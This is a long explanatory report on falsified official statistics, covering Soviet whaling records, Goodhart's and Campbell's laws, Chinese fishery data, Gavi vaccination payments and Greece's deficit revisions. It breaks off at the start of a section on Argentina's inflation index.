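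Other observers helped crews falsify the records by letting them report three undersized whales as two larger ones. This hid the undersized whales while keeping the recorded weight plausible. Phil Clapham, who worked with Ivashchenko on the records, told Hakai Magazine that observers and crews talked about it like a football result. The observer would ask, "So what's the score?" and the crew would answer 3–2.

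Nobody has established how many whales are missing from the Soviet records after 1972. Brownell and colleagues asked the Scientific Committee to find out whether enough documents survived to work out the number. Until then, scientists had generally assumed that the later Soviet data were reliable, and the Committee needed them for its assessments of Antarctic minke whales.

### Yablokov's disclosure

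The true figures came to light after the Soviet Union collapsed. Peter Best, a South African biologist studying southern right whales, could find records of only 13 fetuses. Alexey Yablokov, a Russian whale scientist, heard about this and offered data on many more, about 150 according to Pacific Standard and several hundred according to Clapham and Ivashchenko. The species had been protected from whaling since 1935, and Best realised that even 150 fetuses would mean Soviet fleets had killed at least one or two thousand of the whales; the actual total was over 3,000.

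Yablokov was by then an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, and Brownell arranged for him to speak at a marine mammal conference in Galveston, Texas. There, in November 1993, he told about 1,500 scientists that the Soviet Union had been whaling illegally for decades and had sent the Commission false figures. (Clapham and Ivashchenko date the speech to December, but most accounts give November.) *Nature* published a letter from him with some of the details on 13 January 1994, according to *Commercial Whaling* (1994), a briefing by IFAW, an animal welfare charity that campaigns against the whaling industry.

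Yablokov did not yet know how many whales were missing. The ministry had routinely destroyed most of the original records, and according to the editors of Berzin's memoir, people who had promoted the illegal hunt destroyed more after the government changed. The reconstruction therefore depended on records that individual scientists had kept.

Dmitri Tormosov, who had sailed as a biologist and at times as an inspector, had kept the most records. He saved more than 57,000 of the whale passports that the fleets were supposed to burn. They came mainly from the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* fleet and covered 15 seasons. Pacific Standard reported that he quietly told colleagues to save the forms, while Science reported that he took them from a ministry laboratory one page at a time. In both accounts, the forms ended up in his potato cellar.

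### Rebuilding the catch record

Tormosov, Mikhalev, Berzin and Vyacheslav Zemsky, another former fleet biologist, compared the surviving papers with the official returns. Yablokov (1997), in *On the Soviet Whaling Falsification, 1947-1972*, estimated that their first results covered about 85 to 90 percent of Soviet whaling in the Southern Hemisphere. The biologists counted 48,651 humpbacks, 70 fewer than the total that researchers now use. The two counts rest largely on the same documents, so their agreement doesn't prove that the documents are right.

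Evidence from the whale populations is more persuasive. In 1991 Scott Baker, a biologist working in New Zealand, went looking for humpbacks in the Cook Strait, one of their old migration routes. Local people told him they had not seen one for 30 years. Yet humpbacks off Australia, which fed in the same Antarctic waters, were recovering. When researchers sorted the corrected catches by area, they found that Soviet fleets had hunted the humpbacks of Oceania especially heavily around 1960, which could explain the difference. The corrected catches also fit the unexplained deaths that Chittleborough had calculated without access to any Soviet document.

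The North Pacific figures took longer to correct because nobody had saved a comparable set of forms. An American government laboratory obtained internal reports by scientists aboard the Soviet fleets there, and described them in the Alaska Fisheries Science Center's *Disappearing Right Whales and the Secrets of Soviet Whaling*. Ivashchenko later found thousands more pages, which Clapham had thought were shredded, in an archive in Vladivostok.

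The Commission's Scientific Committee accepted the revised record for the Southern Hemisphere, but the Russian delegation protested when Yablokov presented the data at the Commission's 1996 meeting. William Rossiter, who introduced Yablokov's article for an American conservation society, wrote that Russia's foreign ministry and state fisheries committee had charged Yablokov with passing state secrets. In 2008 the editors of Berzin's memoir reported that the Russian government still wanted all interpretations of what it called "alternative catch data" submitted to it for review.

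Scientists disagree about how far the case applies to whaling today. Lars Walløe, a Norwegian whale scientist, told Science that whalers now hunt for meat rather than oil and no longer have the same incentive to deceive. Holt disagreed, and wanted a watertight international system of checks before commercial whaling resumed. In IFAW's briefing, he had argued that whale meat is valuable enough to tempt poachers. He pointed to Norway's own minke whalers, who in 1984 had left up to a quarter of their catch out of the statistics. He also argued that the Commission's proposed method for setting quotas relied on past catches, so countries that had under-reported would receive larger quotas. The Scientific Committee considered the method robust even to large-scale cheating.

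## Targets that reward false figures: fish catches, vaccinations and provincial output

Soviet whalers and their inspectors falsified catches partly because their pay depended on a production target. By the mid-1970s, Campbell and Goodhart had each described the problem with such targets in general terms. Campbell's law and Goodhart's law describe different failures, though people often treat them as the same idea.

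### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, stated his law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a number to make social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He used American police forces as an example of both. Under pressure to solve a higher proportion of crimes, some officers put off recording complaints until they had solved them, which falsified the figure. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some they had not committed, which corrupted sentencing.

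Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his better comparisons came from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

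Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks set monetary targets, relying on statistical relationships that had held in the past. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that these relationships seemed to break down worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, as a throwaway joke, that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity may have been real but depended on the institutions that existed when people collected the data.

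Goodhart's law can apply even when everyone reports honestly. A central bank can measure the money supply accurately and find that it no longer predicts what it used to. Campbell's law is about people who are judged by a number and may falsify it or change their work to suit it. In another of Campbell's examples, a Soviet nail factory with a target set by weight could report its output truthfully, and pass an audit of that weight, while making too many large nails.

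### When it pays to inflate a figure

A simple model shows when an official gains by falsifying. Suppose his true result falls short of a target. If he inflates the figure, he receives a reward R, and the faking costs him c in time, forged records or favours. With probability p somebody detects the false figure, and he then pays a penalty F. If he keeps the reward even when caught, inflating the figure pays when

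R > p × F + c

Suppose an official's reward for a false figure is worth $10,000, faking it costs him $1,000, and the penalty if he is caught is $50,000. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $5,000 and the fraud's total expected cost is $6,000, so he comes out $4,000 ahead on average. He breaks even when the chance is 18 percent. At 20 percent the expected cost is $11,000, and he does better to report the truth.

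Now suppose that the checker receives $2,000 when the official reaches the target and nothing for exposing him, so she loses money by doing her job. If she looks away, only an outsider can catch him, with a chance of, say, 2 percent. The fraud now costs him $2,000 and gains him $8,000 net. Punishment alone would deter him only if the penalty exceeded $450,000, nine times the original. The checker may also help to make the records consistent, as the Soviet whaling inspectors did, which lowers c. If she would share the blame, a heavier penalty gives her another reason to keep quiet.

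The incentive to inflate figures also depends on the form of the reward. A bonus for reaching a target gives officials a reason to inflate only if they would otherwise miss it, and only up to the target, while a payment for each unit gives all of them a reason to keep adding units. The model leaves out conscience, and real officials can only guess at p.

### Chinese fish catches

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles the world's fishery statistics, mainly from governments' reports. From the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, China reported a steep rise in its sea catch. Watson, Pang and Pauly (2001) argued in *The Marine Fisheries of China* that much of this rise came from local officials reporting false increases. Officials in the fishing sector filled in the report forms themselves, and their promotions depended closely on local increases in production.

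Reported catches of the large yellow croaker, a valuable coastal fish, illustrate the problem. Overfishing had depleted the species by the late 1970s, and fishing effort kept growing. The average length of the fish landed fell from 21.4 centimetres in 1959 to 15.4 in 1999. Yet reported catches from the East China Sea rose steadily after a low in the mid-1980s. Restocking cannot explain the rise, because it began only in 1997.

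Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly then tested the national total. They estimated the catch in some 176,000 cells of ocean and derived an equation for how it varied with depth, surface temperature and plant growth, according to Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*. The equation gave reasonable results for most of the world, but its predictions near China were consistently lower than the reported catch. For 1999 it predicted 5.5 million tonnes, as The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures* reported, while China had declared 10.1 million. After correcting the Chinese figures and excluding the Peruvian anchoveta catch, which fluctuates wildly, they found that the world catch had probably been falling since 1988.

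A Chinese fisheries official named Yang replied that fishing was too small a part of the economy for anyone to have a reason to exaggerate. But the Associated Press (2001) pointed out that a month earlier, a spokesman for his own ministry had said that until two years before, local officials had won promotion for increases in the catch.

FAO had suspected the figures for about six years, because the supply of fish calculated from production and trade had begun to grow faster than the amount Chinese households said they ate. Some of this gap was innocent, because statisticians had counted fish fed to farmed fish as human food. *Fishery Statistics*, FAO's reply to the two researchers, said that their model rested on many assumptions and uncertain data, but accepted the result as a further sign of a problem. It also rejected the common claim that FAO must print whatever governments send. FAO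 sometimes sets a suspect figure aside and publishes its own estimate. With China it chose meetings, seminars and a pilot survey instead, and began to show China separately in most of its analyses. The world's supply of sea-caught food fish per person looked stable from the mid-1970s when China was included, but without China it fell from 11.8 kilograms in 1986 to 9.3 in 1999.

China's central government tried to remove the incentive to exaggerate catches by announcing a policy of zero growth. This may have stopped the exaggeration from getting worse, but officials can also report falsely flat figures to meet a zero-growth target. The agricultural census of 2006 provided a better check. According to GreenFacts, it was the first to include questions about fisheries. Afterwards China cut its estimate of the marine catch by 13.3 percent, according to FAO, and the National Bureau of Statistics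 of China adjusted its output series back to 1997.

That cut is much smaller than the 46 percent gap between the model and the declared catch for 1999. The exaggeration may have shrunk by 2006, the revision may have been incomplete, or the model's estimate may have been too low. Hakai Magazine's *Is China's Hands-Off Approach to Fisheries Producing More Fish?* offers some support for the last possibility. It describes how Chinese boats catch both predators and prey, which puts unusual pressure on the ecosystem and might allow larger catches than a model based on other seas would predict.

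In distant waters, by contrast, China seems to have under-reported its catch. Pauly and other colleagues estimated that its long-distance fleets caught as much as 4.6 million tonnes a year between 2000 and 2011, against 368,000 reported, according to UBC's *Nations negotiate fishing in Arctic high seas* (2016). Local officials had gained from a large coastal catch, but a government has more reason to play down a large catch in other countries' waters, often taken under secret access agreements.

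### Output figures from the provinces

The fishery figures came from a national system in which local officials reported on their own success. Counties sent figures to prefectures, prefectures to provinces, and provinces to Beijing. The economist Robert Dernberger, whom Watson and colleagues quote, thought errors would not cancel out along the way, because every locality had the same reasons to err in the same direction.

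A 1984 law forbade political interference with statistics, but misreporting continued and may have grown worse. A nationwide check in 1997 found 60,000 violations of the law, 57 percent of which involved misreporting or tampering with data. The deputy director of the State Statistical Bureau said that totals from provinces, cities and counties were less reliable than national economic figures. Exaggeration was worst in figures for firms owned by townships and villages. Local government officials, the people best placed to expose false reports, explicitly supported most of them. In the model's terms, the law set a penalty but did little to raise the chance of detection.

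The bureau had more success when it bypassed the reporting chain. After the first national agricultural census, in 1997, China cut its figures for meat production by about a quarter. Zhu Zhixin, who ran the bureau in 2000, conceded that the country still lacked a sound statistical system.

### Paying for each vaccinated child

In the early 2000s, Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccination in poor countries, paid governments for vaccinating more infants and relied on each country's own health service to count them. Its Immunisation Services Support programme paid $20 for each additional infant reported to have received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi required an audit of the data, but an audit that compares clinics' records with national totals cannot easily detect injections that a clinic recorded but never gave.

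Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared official figures with household surveys and estimated vaccination coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. They found that the gap between reports and surveys was larger when a country was receiving payments from Gavi, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them. In the 51 countries that received payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid out $290 million, but the survey count would have justified about $150 million.

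Countries varied widely around the average. According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), 39 of the 51 countries overstated the increase, six by a factor of four, and eight understated it. Niger and Mali reported coverage of almost 100 percent when surveys found about half.

Part of the gap predated the payments, however. According to figures from IHME, the institute behind the study, reported coverage worldwide was 81 percent when Gavi began and survey coverage was 69 percent, a gap of 12 points. By 2006 the figures were 90 and 74 percent, a gap of 16 points.

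Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, found the same effect in Africa. Across 41 countries, the payments led governments to overestimate coverage by 5 percent, according to the Center for Global Development, the think tank that published an earlier version of their paper. They also found that when governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, official enrolment figures diverged from survey estimates. Quartz's *The infrastructure Africa really needs is better data reporting* reported that official enrolment was too high in 15 of the 21 countries they examined. These false figures misled the national government itself, so a ministry could pass on an inflated total in good faith.

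Gavi and its partners disputed parts of this. Gavi argued that surveys tend to give lower figures, perhaps because mothers forget which vaccinations their children have had. Forgetting could explain a constant gap, but not easily one that widened with the payments. Gavi also said in its *Immunisation services support (ISS) update* that it had cleared 35 of the 51 countries, because their figures resembled the estimates of the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF or fell within the study's margin of error, or because they had received no reward. The resemblance to WHO and UNICEF estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, since both agencies use countries' own reports among their sources, and Lim and colleagues had found the two agencies' estimates too high as well.

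Gavi suspended the payments while a group of experts reviewed the evidence, though nobody had found that countries misused the money. The experts advised basing rewards on the WHO and UNICEF estimates. According to the Center for Global Development, later rules also made performance payments depend on independent assessments of the data.

### The case for targets

Targets can also improve both the work and the accuracy of the figures reported. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* examined nine countries in the Gavi programme that had been audited twice between 2002 and 2005. Reporting had become more accurate, and coverage had risen in eight of the nine. But all nine were receiving support, so the study cannot show what would have happened without it.

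Household surveys provide stronger evidence, because the health service doesn't compile them. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* found that survey-measured coverage with the same vaccine rose by about 8 percentage points in eligible countries, with a range of 2 to 14. This estimate covers all of Gavi's support, including free vaccines, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the $20 payments. Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues (2019), in *Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates*, compared countries just above and below the income limit for support. They found that much of the aid for cheap, established vaccines paid for vaccinations that would have happened anyway, though this may not hold for the poorest countries, which are far from that limit. Some children probably did benefit from the programme, even though its official results were exaggerated.

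Whether a target leads to false figures depends largely on who does the measuring and whether they gain from the result. Chinese fishery officials and African clinics counted their own successes, whereas census takers and survey interviewers could report a low number without losing a promotion or a grant. Gavi still relied on governments because it needed prompt figures and wanted to strengthen national record-keeping rather than build a separate system. A donor with these aims can pay on the prompt figures and check them against a survey later, as long as governments know in advance that the survey will affect what they are paid.

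Independent measurement makes a figure harder to falsify, but people may still meet the target without doing the work it was meant to encourage. Campbell described an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors taught struggling pupils and earned more if test scores rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had been teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that they had agreed to raise scores on that test.

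## Greece's deficit figures, 1997 to the present

Greece joined the euro in 2001 after understating its deficits, and it understated them again in the years before its debt crisis. Both times, the larger figures came out soon after an election brought another party to power. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had doubted the Greek figures for years, but it could not inspect the accounts behind them.

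### The limits and the notifications

The EU treaty requires member states to avoid excessive deficits. A protocol attached to it limits a government's deficit to 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the country's annual output, and its debt to 60 percent. A country above the debt limit can still satisfy the rules if its debt is falling towards 60 percent fast enough. Greece reported debt of more than 100 percent of GDP in the late 1990s, so its case for joining the euro depended heavily on its deficit.

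The deficit covers "general government", meaning central government, regional and local authorities, and social security funds combined. A surplus in one part reduces the total deficit, and payments from one part to another should cancel out.

Twice a year, each government notifies the European Commission of its deficit and debt. The deadlines were 1 March and 1 September until 2005, and governments have since reported in April and October. Each notification covers the four previous years and gives a planned figure for the current year. According to Eurostat's *Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures* (2004), its staff analysed the past figures, discussed them with national officials and published them in a press release, where they could add reservations about figures they doubted. They also visited each country about every two years. They did not check the planned figure,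 which was only a forecast.

The reporting system had other weaknesses besides Eurostat's lack of audit powers. The European Commission admitted in its *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) that the system assumed good faith and made no provision for fraud. The rules on statistical methods also applied only to bodies that a country had named as statistical authorities. Greece had named its statistical service and its central bank, but not the finance ministry, which compiled the tables for central government.

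### The 2004 revision

In March 2004 Greece reported a deficit of 1.7 percent of GDP for 2003. A new government took office that month and ordered an audit, and by September the figure had risen to 4.6 percent. The deficit for 2000 rose from 2.0 to 4.1 percent, and those for 2001 and 2002 each rose from 1.4 to 3.7 percent. Eurostat and the Greek authorities then corrected the earlier years, raising the 1997 deficit from 4.0 to 6.6 percent and the 1998 deficit from 2.5 to 4.3 percent. The corrections for 1997–2003 averaged 2.1 percent of GDP, and the corrected deficit exceeded 3 percent every year, as BBC News' *Greece warned on false euro data* reported.

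The figure for 1999 mattered most, because EU governments relied on it in 2000 when they decided that Greece could join the euro. Eurostat raised it from 1.8 to 3.4 percent. *The Greek data crises* (Andersen, 2020) gives a much larger change, from 1.6 percent in a report of May 2000 to an eventual 5.8 percent. The 5.8 percent figure probably includes revisions made after 2004.

On Eurostat's figures, Greece's breach of the 3 percent limit in 1999 depended on a few entries. Unrecorded military equipment added €974 million, or 0.86 percent of GDP, to the deficit. Greece had also recorded some payments to state companies as share purchases, which do not count towards the deficit, and correcting this added another 0.73 percent. The deficit exceeded 3 percent only with both corrections. The timing of the military spending was also uncertain. The rules required Greece to record equipment on delivery,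 but it had no delivery records, so Eurostat accepted the dates of payment. Over several years the two methods give the same total, but they can put spending in different years. If half of the €974 million had belonged in other years, the 1999 deficit would have been about 3 percent. If the deficit was instead 5.8 percent, the timing would make little difference.

The missing military spending accounted for 1.9 of the 2.1 percentage points in the revision of the 2000 deficit. In 1996 Greek officials had told Eurostat that the armed forces kept important data secret from the people compiling the national accounts. In 2002 they said that they now had full information on deliveries, and Eurostat considered the matter closed. Two years later they admitted that neither the statistical service nor the finance ministry had received any such information since 1997. Most military equipment bought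 with borrowed money had therefore never been counted in the deficit.

Greece also left postponed interest out of both its deficit and its debt, although this interest increased what the government owed. From 1995 the government had an agreement with some major banks, most of which it owned, to postpone interest on its bonds from year to year. For 1997, the correction to the debt was €4.7 billion, or almost 5 percent of GDP. Eurostat had asked Greece in 1997 to include this interest in its figures, and Greek officials had promised in 1998 to do so.

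Greece's finance minister admitted in November 2004 that the deficit had not been below 3 percent since 1999, but Commission officials said the country's place in the euro was not in question (DW's *Greece Admits Breaking Rules* (2004)). The European Commission began legal proceedings on 1 December over how Greece supplied its data, according to its *Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2004). On the same day, the Commission acknowledged that Eurostat's work had also fallen short (European Commission, 2004).

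### Closer checks, 2005–2009

After the 2004 revision, the Commission asked for powers close to those of an auditor, including regular in-depth visits to every member state. The member states agreed to less. A 2005 regulation allowed Eurostat to make "methodological visits" only where it saw substantial risks. Eurostat had to limit these visits to statistical questions and deal with the offices that prepared the notifications.

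Greece was the only country to receive such visits in the following years. By January 2010 Eurostat had made ten visits of all kinds there since 2004. Some of this work improved the figures. In April 2008 Greece reported a deficit of 2.8 percent for 2007, just below the limit. A government that spends more than it receives must borrow or run down its assets, so its deficit should match the changes in its debts and bank balances. Eurostat noticed an unexplained discrepancy of 0.6 percent of GDP between the two in Greece's accounts. After two more visits, the reported deficit for 2007 rose to 3.5 percent.

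Eurostat was less able to test what officials told it. In spring 2009 it asked whether public hospitals owed their suppliers more than Greece had reported, and the health ministry sent signed letters certifying the figures. Eurostat also asked about €50 million that the government had put into two state companies, Themis and Tram. Such money can count as an investment if the company is profitable, but otherwise counts as spending. Greek officials replied that both companies were profitable, but confirmed in November that neither was.

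In April 2009, Eurostat accepted Greece's reported deficit of 5.0 percent for 2008, after persuading Greece to raise the figure from 4.8 percent. The Commission later wrote that, with hindsight, the decision to accept the figure did not appear appropriate.

### The 2009 revision

On 2 October 2009, two days before a general election, Greece sent Eurostat a heavily revised notification. Eurostat asked for explanations, and received no answer to its second set of questions for nine days. By then the opposition had won the election. On the afternoon of 21 October, the day before Eurostat was due to publish, Greece replaced the whole notification. The 2008 deficit was now 7.7 percent, and the planned 2009 deficit was 12.5 percent, up from 3.7 percent in the spring.

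In the previous days, the head of the statistical service had been contacting Eurostat to complain of political interference. He said that the finance ministry's accounting office had first given him tables showing 6.7 percent for 2008, then told him not to send them until its officials had met the minister, and finally ordered him to send new ones regardless of any objections. Eurostat published the figures with a reservation.

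The 2008 deficit figure covered a completed year, while the 3.7 percent for 2009 had been a forecast. The Commission attributed the increase in the forecast to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions, so the 8.8-point difference cannot all be counted as concealed spending. The figure continued to rise as the accounts for 2009 came in. By November 2010 the deficit for that year was 15.4 percent of GDP, according to Andersen, and the debt was 126 percent instead of 100.

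### Three ways to make a deficit smaller

Greece's social security funds had large surpluses, which offset part of central government's deficit. If central government had a deficit of €10 billion and the funds had a surplus of €4 billion, the combined deficit would be €6 billion. If officials overestimated the surplus by €1 billion, the reported deficit would fall to €5 billion without any change to central government's books.

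Greece overestimated these surpluses by €2.8 billion between 2001 and 2003 because it extrapolated from an old survey. Its surveys improved, but it overestimated again. In October 2009 the statistical service cut the surplus for 2008 by €600 million. It said that more funds had answered its questionnaire, but the replies covered 92 percent of the funds' revenue and spending, up only slightly from 90 percent in April. The cut would have been nearly €1.1 billion if Eurostat had not insisted on a lower surplus that spring.

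A second method involved DEKA, a holding company that the government created in 1997 to manage businesses it planned to privatise. Greece kept DEKA outside general government until 2002, when Eurostat had it moved inside. From then on, any payment from the state budget to DEKA should have cancelled out, as spending for one and income for the other. But the European Commission's *Annex 1* (2010) describes how Greece recorded the income in DEKA's accounts and left the spending out of the budget figures it sent to Eurostat. The budget paid DEKA €763 million in 2003 and €640 million in 2004, so the omission reduced the reported deficit by those amounts.

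Eurostat discovered this in 2006 by comparing DEKA's accounts with the state budget accounts, and Greece corrected it. The comparison needed no audit powers because both sets of figures came from the Greek government.

A third method was to leave out unpaid bills. Medicines that a hospital receives in 2008 count as spending in 2008, even if the hospital pays the supplier years later. In 2005 Greece admitted that it had left about €1.3 billion of such bills out of its figures for 2002–2004 and assured Eurostat that this would not happen again. Its statistical service surveyed the hospitals and then reported less than the survey showed. For 2008 the hospitals declared €1,153 million in new unpaid bills, and the service reported €535 million. For 2005–2008 as a whole, it reported €2,277 million out of €3,282 million.

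The service explained it had judged the survey figures too high and that a health ministry letter of April 2009 had put the outstanding debt at only €2.2 billion. But it also said that its national accounts division had not made the decision, which implied that someone more senior had. No one had told Eurostat of any adjustment.

### Deliberate misreporting and weak methods

In its January 2010 report, the Commission went through the accounts item by item and judged whether each error was deliberate. The table lists the main items that affected the deficit for 2008.

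| Item | Amount | Commission's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Interest owed on government debt | €450 million | Deliberate, by the accounting office |
| Money from closed government accounts counted as revenue | €300 million | Deliberate, by the accounting office |
| Receipts from cancelled swaps counted as revenue | €210 million | Deliberate, by the accounting office |
| Hospital bills declared in the survey but not reported | €618 million | Deliberate |
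| EU grants, in the notification of 2 October only | About €200 million | Deliberate, by the statistical service |
| Calls on state loan guarantees | €218 million | Unwillingness to follow the rules |
| Tax revenue | €650 million | Probably an error of estimation |
| Payments to DEKA | €230 million | Probably an error of method |
| Social security surplus | €600 million | Not yet clear |
| Old hospital debts added on 21 October | €2,500 million | Wrong decision, which raised the deficit |

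The interest payments show how the Commission could establish intent. By March 2009, the accounting office's debt division had calculated the correct adjustment of €495 million, but its superiors sent the statistical service a figure of €45 million. For the cancelled swaps, someone had entered the necessary correction in the table and then offset it with an equal entry of the opposite sign. The accounting office claimed to have sent the right figures and said it could not explain the wrong ones. The statistical service then gave Eurostat the office's emails from March, with the altered tables attached. Greek data have also looked suspicious in digit tests, but such tests could not have shown which office changed a number.

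The tax figures were wrong for a more ordinary reason. Officials had to estimate revenue for January and February before the data arrived, and they were too optimistic. But they had earlier told Eurostat that they had some of these data, and this false assurance is partly why the error persisted.

Deliberate misreporting accounts for only a small part of the October revision. The Commission describes upward corrections to the 2008 deficit totalling about €6 billion. The three items it blamed on the accounting office make up €960 million of this, or roughly a sixth.

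The €2.5 billion of old hospital debts was by far the largest correction, and the Commission thought that this too was wrong. The finance ministry had ordered the statistical service to add it, over the service's objections. Nobody knew the true amount of the debts, which had built up over several years, and the government had no justification for putting them all in 2008. The entry was about 1 percent of GDP, matching the difference between the 6.7 percent in the first tables and the 7.7 percent that Greece finally reported. An incoming government has a reason to expose its predecessor's hidden spending, but it can also gain by assigning as much spending as possible to its predecessor's last year.

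### The currency swaps of 2001

Greece's best-known transactions are the currency swaps that the government arranged with the American bank Goldman Sachs in 2001. In a currency swap, two parties exchange payments in one currency for payments in another. Greece had borrowed in dollars and yen and wanted to owe euros instead, which is common and legitimate. But these swaps used past exchange rates that were more favourable to Greece than the market rate.

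If a foreign loan is worth €100 million at the market rate, and the swap converts it at a rate that makes it €90 million, Greece's recorded debt falls by €10 million. Greece must repay this amount to the bank later under the contract, with interest. In economic terms, the bank has made Greece a loan that does not appear in the debt figures. According to Goldman Sachs, the swaps reduced Greece's debt by €2.367 billion, from 105.3 to 103.7 percent of GDP.

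Greece and the bank said the transactions followed Eurostat's rules at the time. Their argument had some merit, because EU rules required governments to convert foreign debt at the rate agreed in the swap contract. Eurostat said that a swap at an artificial rate contains a loan, which the government should have reported as debt, and that Greece had not told it about these swaps. In 2010, Eurostat had Greece add more than €5 billion to its recorded debt for 2009 because of the swaps.

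In September 2008, Eurostat asked Greece why its adjustment for swaps was the largest in Europe relative to GDP, and why its net liabilities on such contracts had reached €8.6 billion and were growing by more than €1 billion a year. Greek officials answered that the law allowed swaps only to protect against risk, and that the few non-standard ones involved very small amounts. That answer gave Eurostat a false impression, regardless of what the rules had allowed in 2001.

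EU governments had already approved Greece's entry to the euro in 2000, using figures for 1999, so the swaps did not get Greece in, although people sometimes claim they did. The swaps mainly affected the debt. The cancelled swaps in the Commission's list of deliberate misreporting were a separate matter and concerned money received in 2008.

### Audit powers and fines

In July 2010 the member states gave Eurostat much of the power they had refused it in 2005. Where Eurostat sees significant risks or problems with a country's data, it can now examine the accounts of public bodies at every level of government, including the underlying transactions. For example, it can compare a hospital's bills with the national total instead of relying on a letter from a ministry.

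A 2011 regulation introduced fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP for euro countries that misrepresent their deficit or debt, intentionally or through serious negligence. Because serious negligence is enough, the Commission does not need evidence of intent, such as the emails of March 2009. Greece was not fined for its earlier misreporting because the rule did not yet exist.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, first fined a country for misreporting in 2015. Spain had to pay €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts. Spain challenged the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2017. In 2018 the Council fined Austria €26.8 million because the province of Salzburg had understated its debt. The Council found serious negligence in both cases, and both fines were far below the maximum.

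In each case a regional government produced the wrong figure, and the state as a whole was liable. This gives national statisticians a reason to check regional figures more carefully. It may do less to deter an official who leaves out bills, because the treasury pays the fine. The fines have also not yet been used against a national government that falsified its own accounts on purpose, which is what the Commission had found in Greece.

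### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greece also passed a law in 2010 to make its statistical office independent, as the IMF had recommended for years. The new office, ELSTAT, began work that summer under Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had spent two decades at the IMF. In November 2010, his office put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent of GDP.

Some Greeks accused him of inflating the deficit. Zoe Georganta, an econometrician on ELSTAT's board, claimed in 2011 that the office had exaggerated it to justify the harsh spending cuts that Greece's lenders demanded. Critics objected in particular that ELSTAT had moved loss-making state enterprises into general government, which added their losses to the deficit.

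The accusation had some plausibility, because the Commission had found that the finance ministry ordered an unjustified increase in the reported 2008 deficit a year earlier. But that happened before Georgiou arrived, and the statistical service had opposed it. Eurostat worked closely with his office on the November 2010 figures and published them without a reservation. It has defended them ever since, saying that they followed the rules that apply to every member state, including those on which enterprises belong to government. Andersen notes that Eurostat accepted Greek data without reservations from 2011 to 2015, after repeatedly refusing to in earlier years. The timing also weakens the claim that the figure caused the cuts, since Greece agreed its first rescue loan in May 2010, when the reported deficit was already 13.6 percent.

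In 2013 prosecutors charged Georgiou and two colleagues with making false statements that had damaged the state, a crime that could carry a life sentence. Greek judges dismissed the charge more than once, but the Supreme Court reopened the case, which did not end until 2019.

In 2017 an Athens appeals court convicted Georgiou of the lesser charge of breach of duty and gave him a suspended two-year sentence, because he had sent the November 2010 figures to Eurostat without a vote of ELSTAT's board. Georgiou argued that European statistical principles made the head of the office solely responsible for its figures, and that a board should not vote on a statistic. The Greek Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the proceedings had been unfair, because the Supreme Court had given no reasons for ignoring his request to refer the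 question to the EU's Court of Justice. The ruling did not decide whether the deficit figure was right.

A former head of Greece's national accounts also won a civil case against Georgiou for "simple slander", over a statement in which Georgiou had defended the revised figures. Under Greek law, a true statement can be simple slander. Georgiou faced the longest legal proceedings of any Greek statistician, although Eurostat accepted his data. No comparable prosecution followed for the figures that the Commission had called deliberate misreporting.

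## Argentina's inflation index, 2007 to the present

In January 2007 the Argentine government took control of the price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute, and dismissed the people who calculated it. For years afterwards INDEC reported inflation of around 10 percent, while independent measurements showed 20 percent or more. Anyone who writes down shop prices can check an inflation rate, whereas Eurostat needed access to the Greek government's accounts to check its deficit. Argentine economists soon began measuring inflation themselves, and the government tried to stop them from publishing the results.

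### How a price index is built

A consumer price index measures changes in the cost of what a typical household buys. The statistical office surveys households to find out what they buy, and weights each category of goods by its share of total spending. Every month, collectors record the prices of specified products in a sample of shops. INDEC gathers about 320,000 prices a month for its present index, according to Diario Huarpe's *Indec actualiza la medición del IPC para reflejar consumos actuales* (2026).

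The economist Alberto Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, sets out a calculation that closely follows the one Latin American statistical offices use. It first averages the price changes within each category, using a geometric mean. If one brand of milk goes up by 10 percent and another by 20 percent, the price of milk rises by √(1.10 × 1.20) − 1, or about 14.9 percent. It then combines the categories according to their weights:

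S = Σ (wⱼ / W) × Iⱼ

Here Iⱼ is the index for category j, wⱼ is its weight, and W is the sum of all the weights. If food makes up 40 percent of spending and food prices double while other prices stay the same, the overall index rises by 40 percent.

An official who wants a lower inflation figure can alter the recorded prices, choose weights or methods that reduce it, or change the final number. He can also leave the calculation alone and press the shops in the sample to hold down their prices, which is one reason to keep the names of those shops secret.

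### The takeover of January 2007

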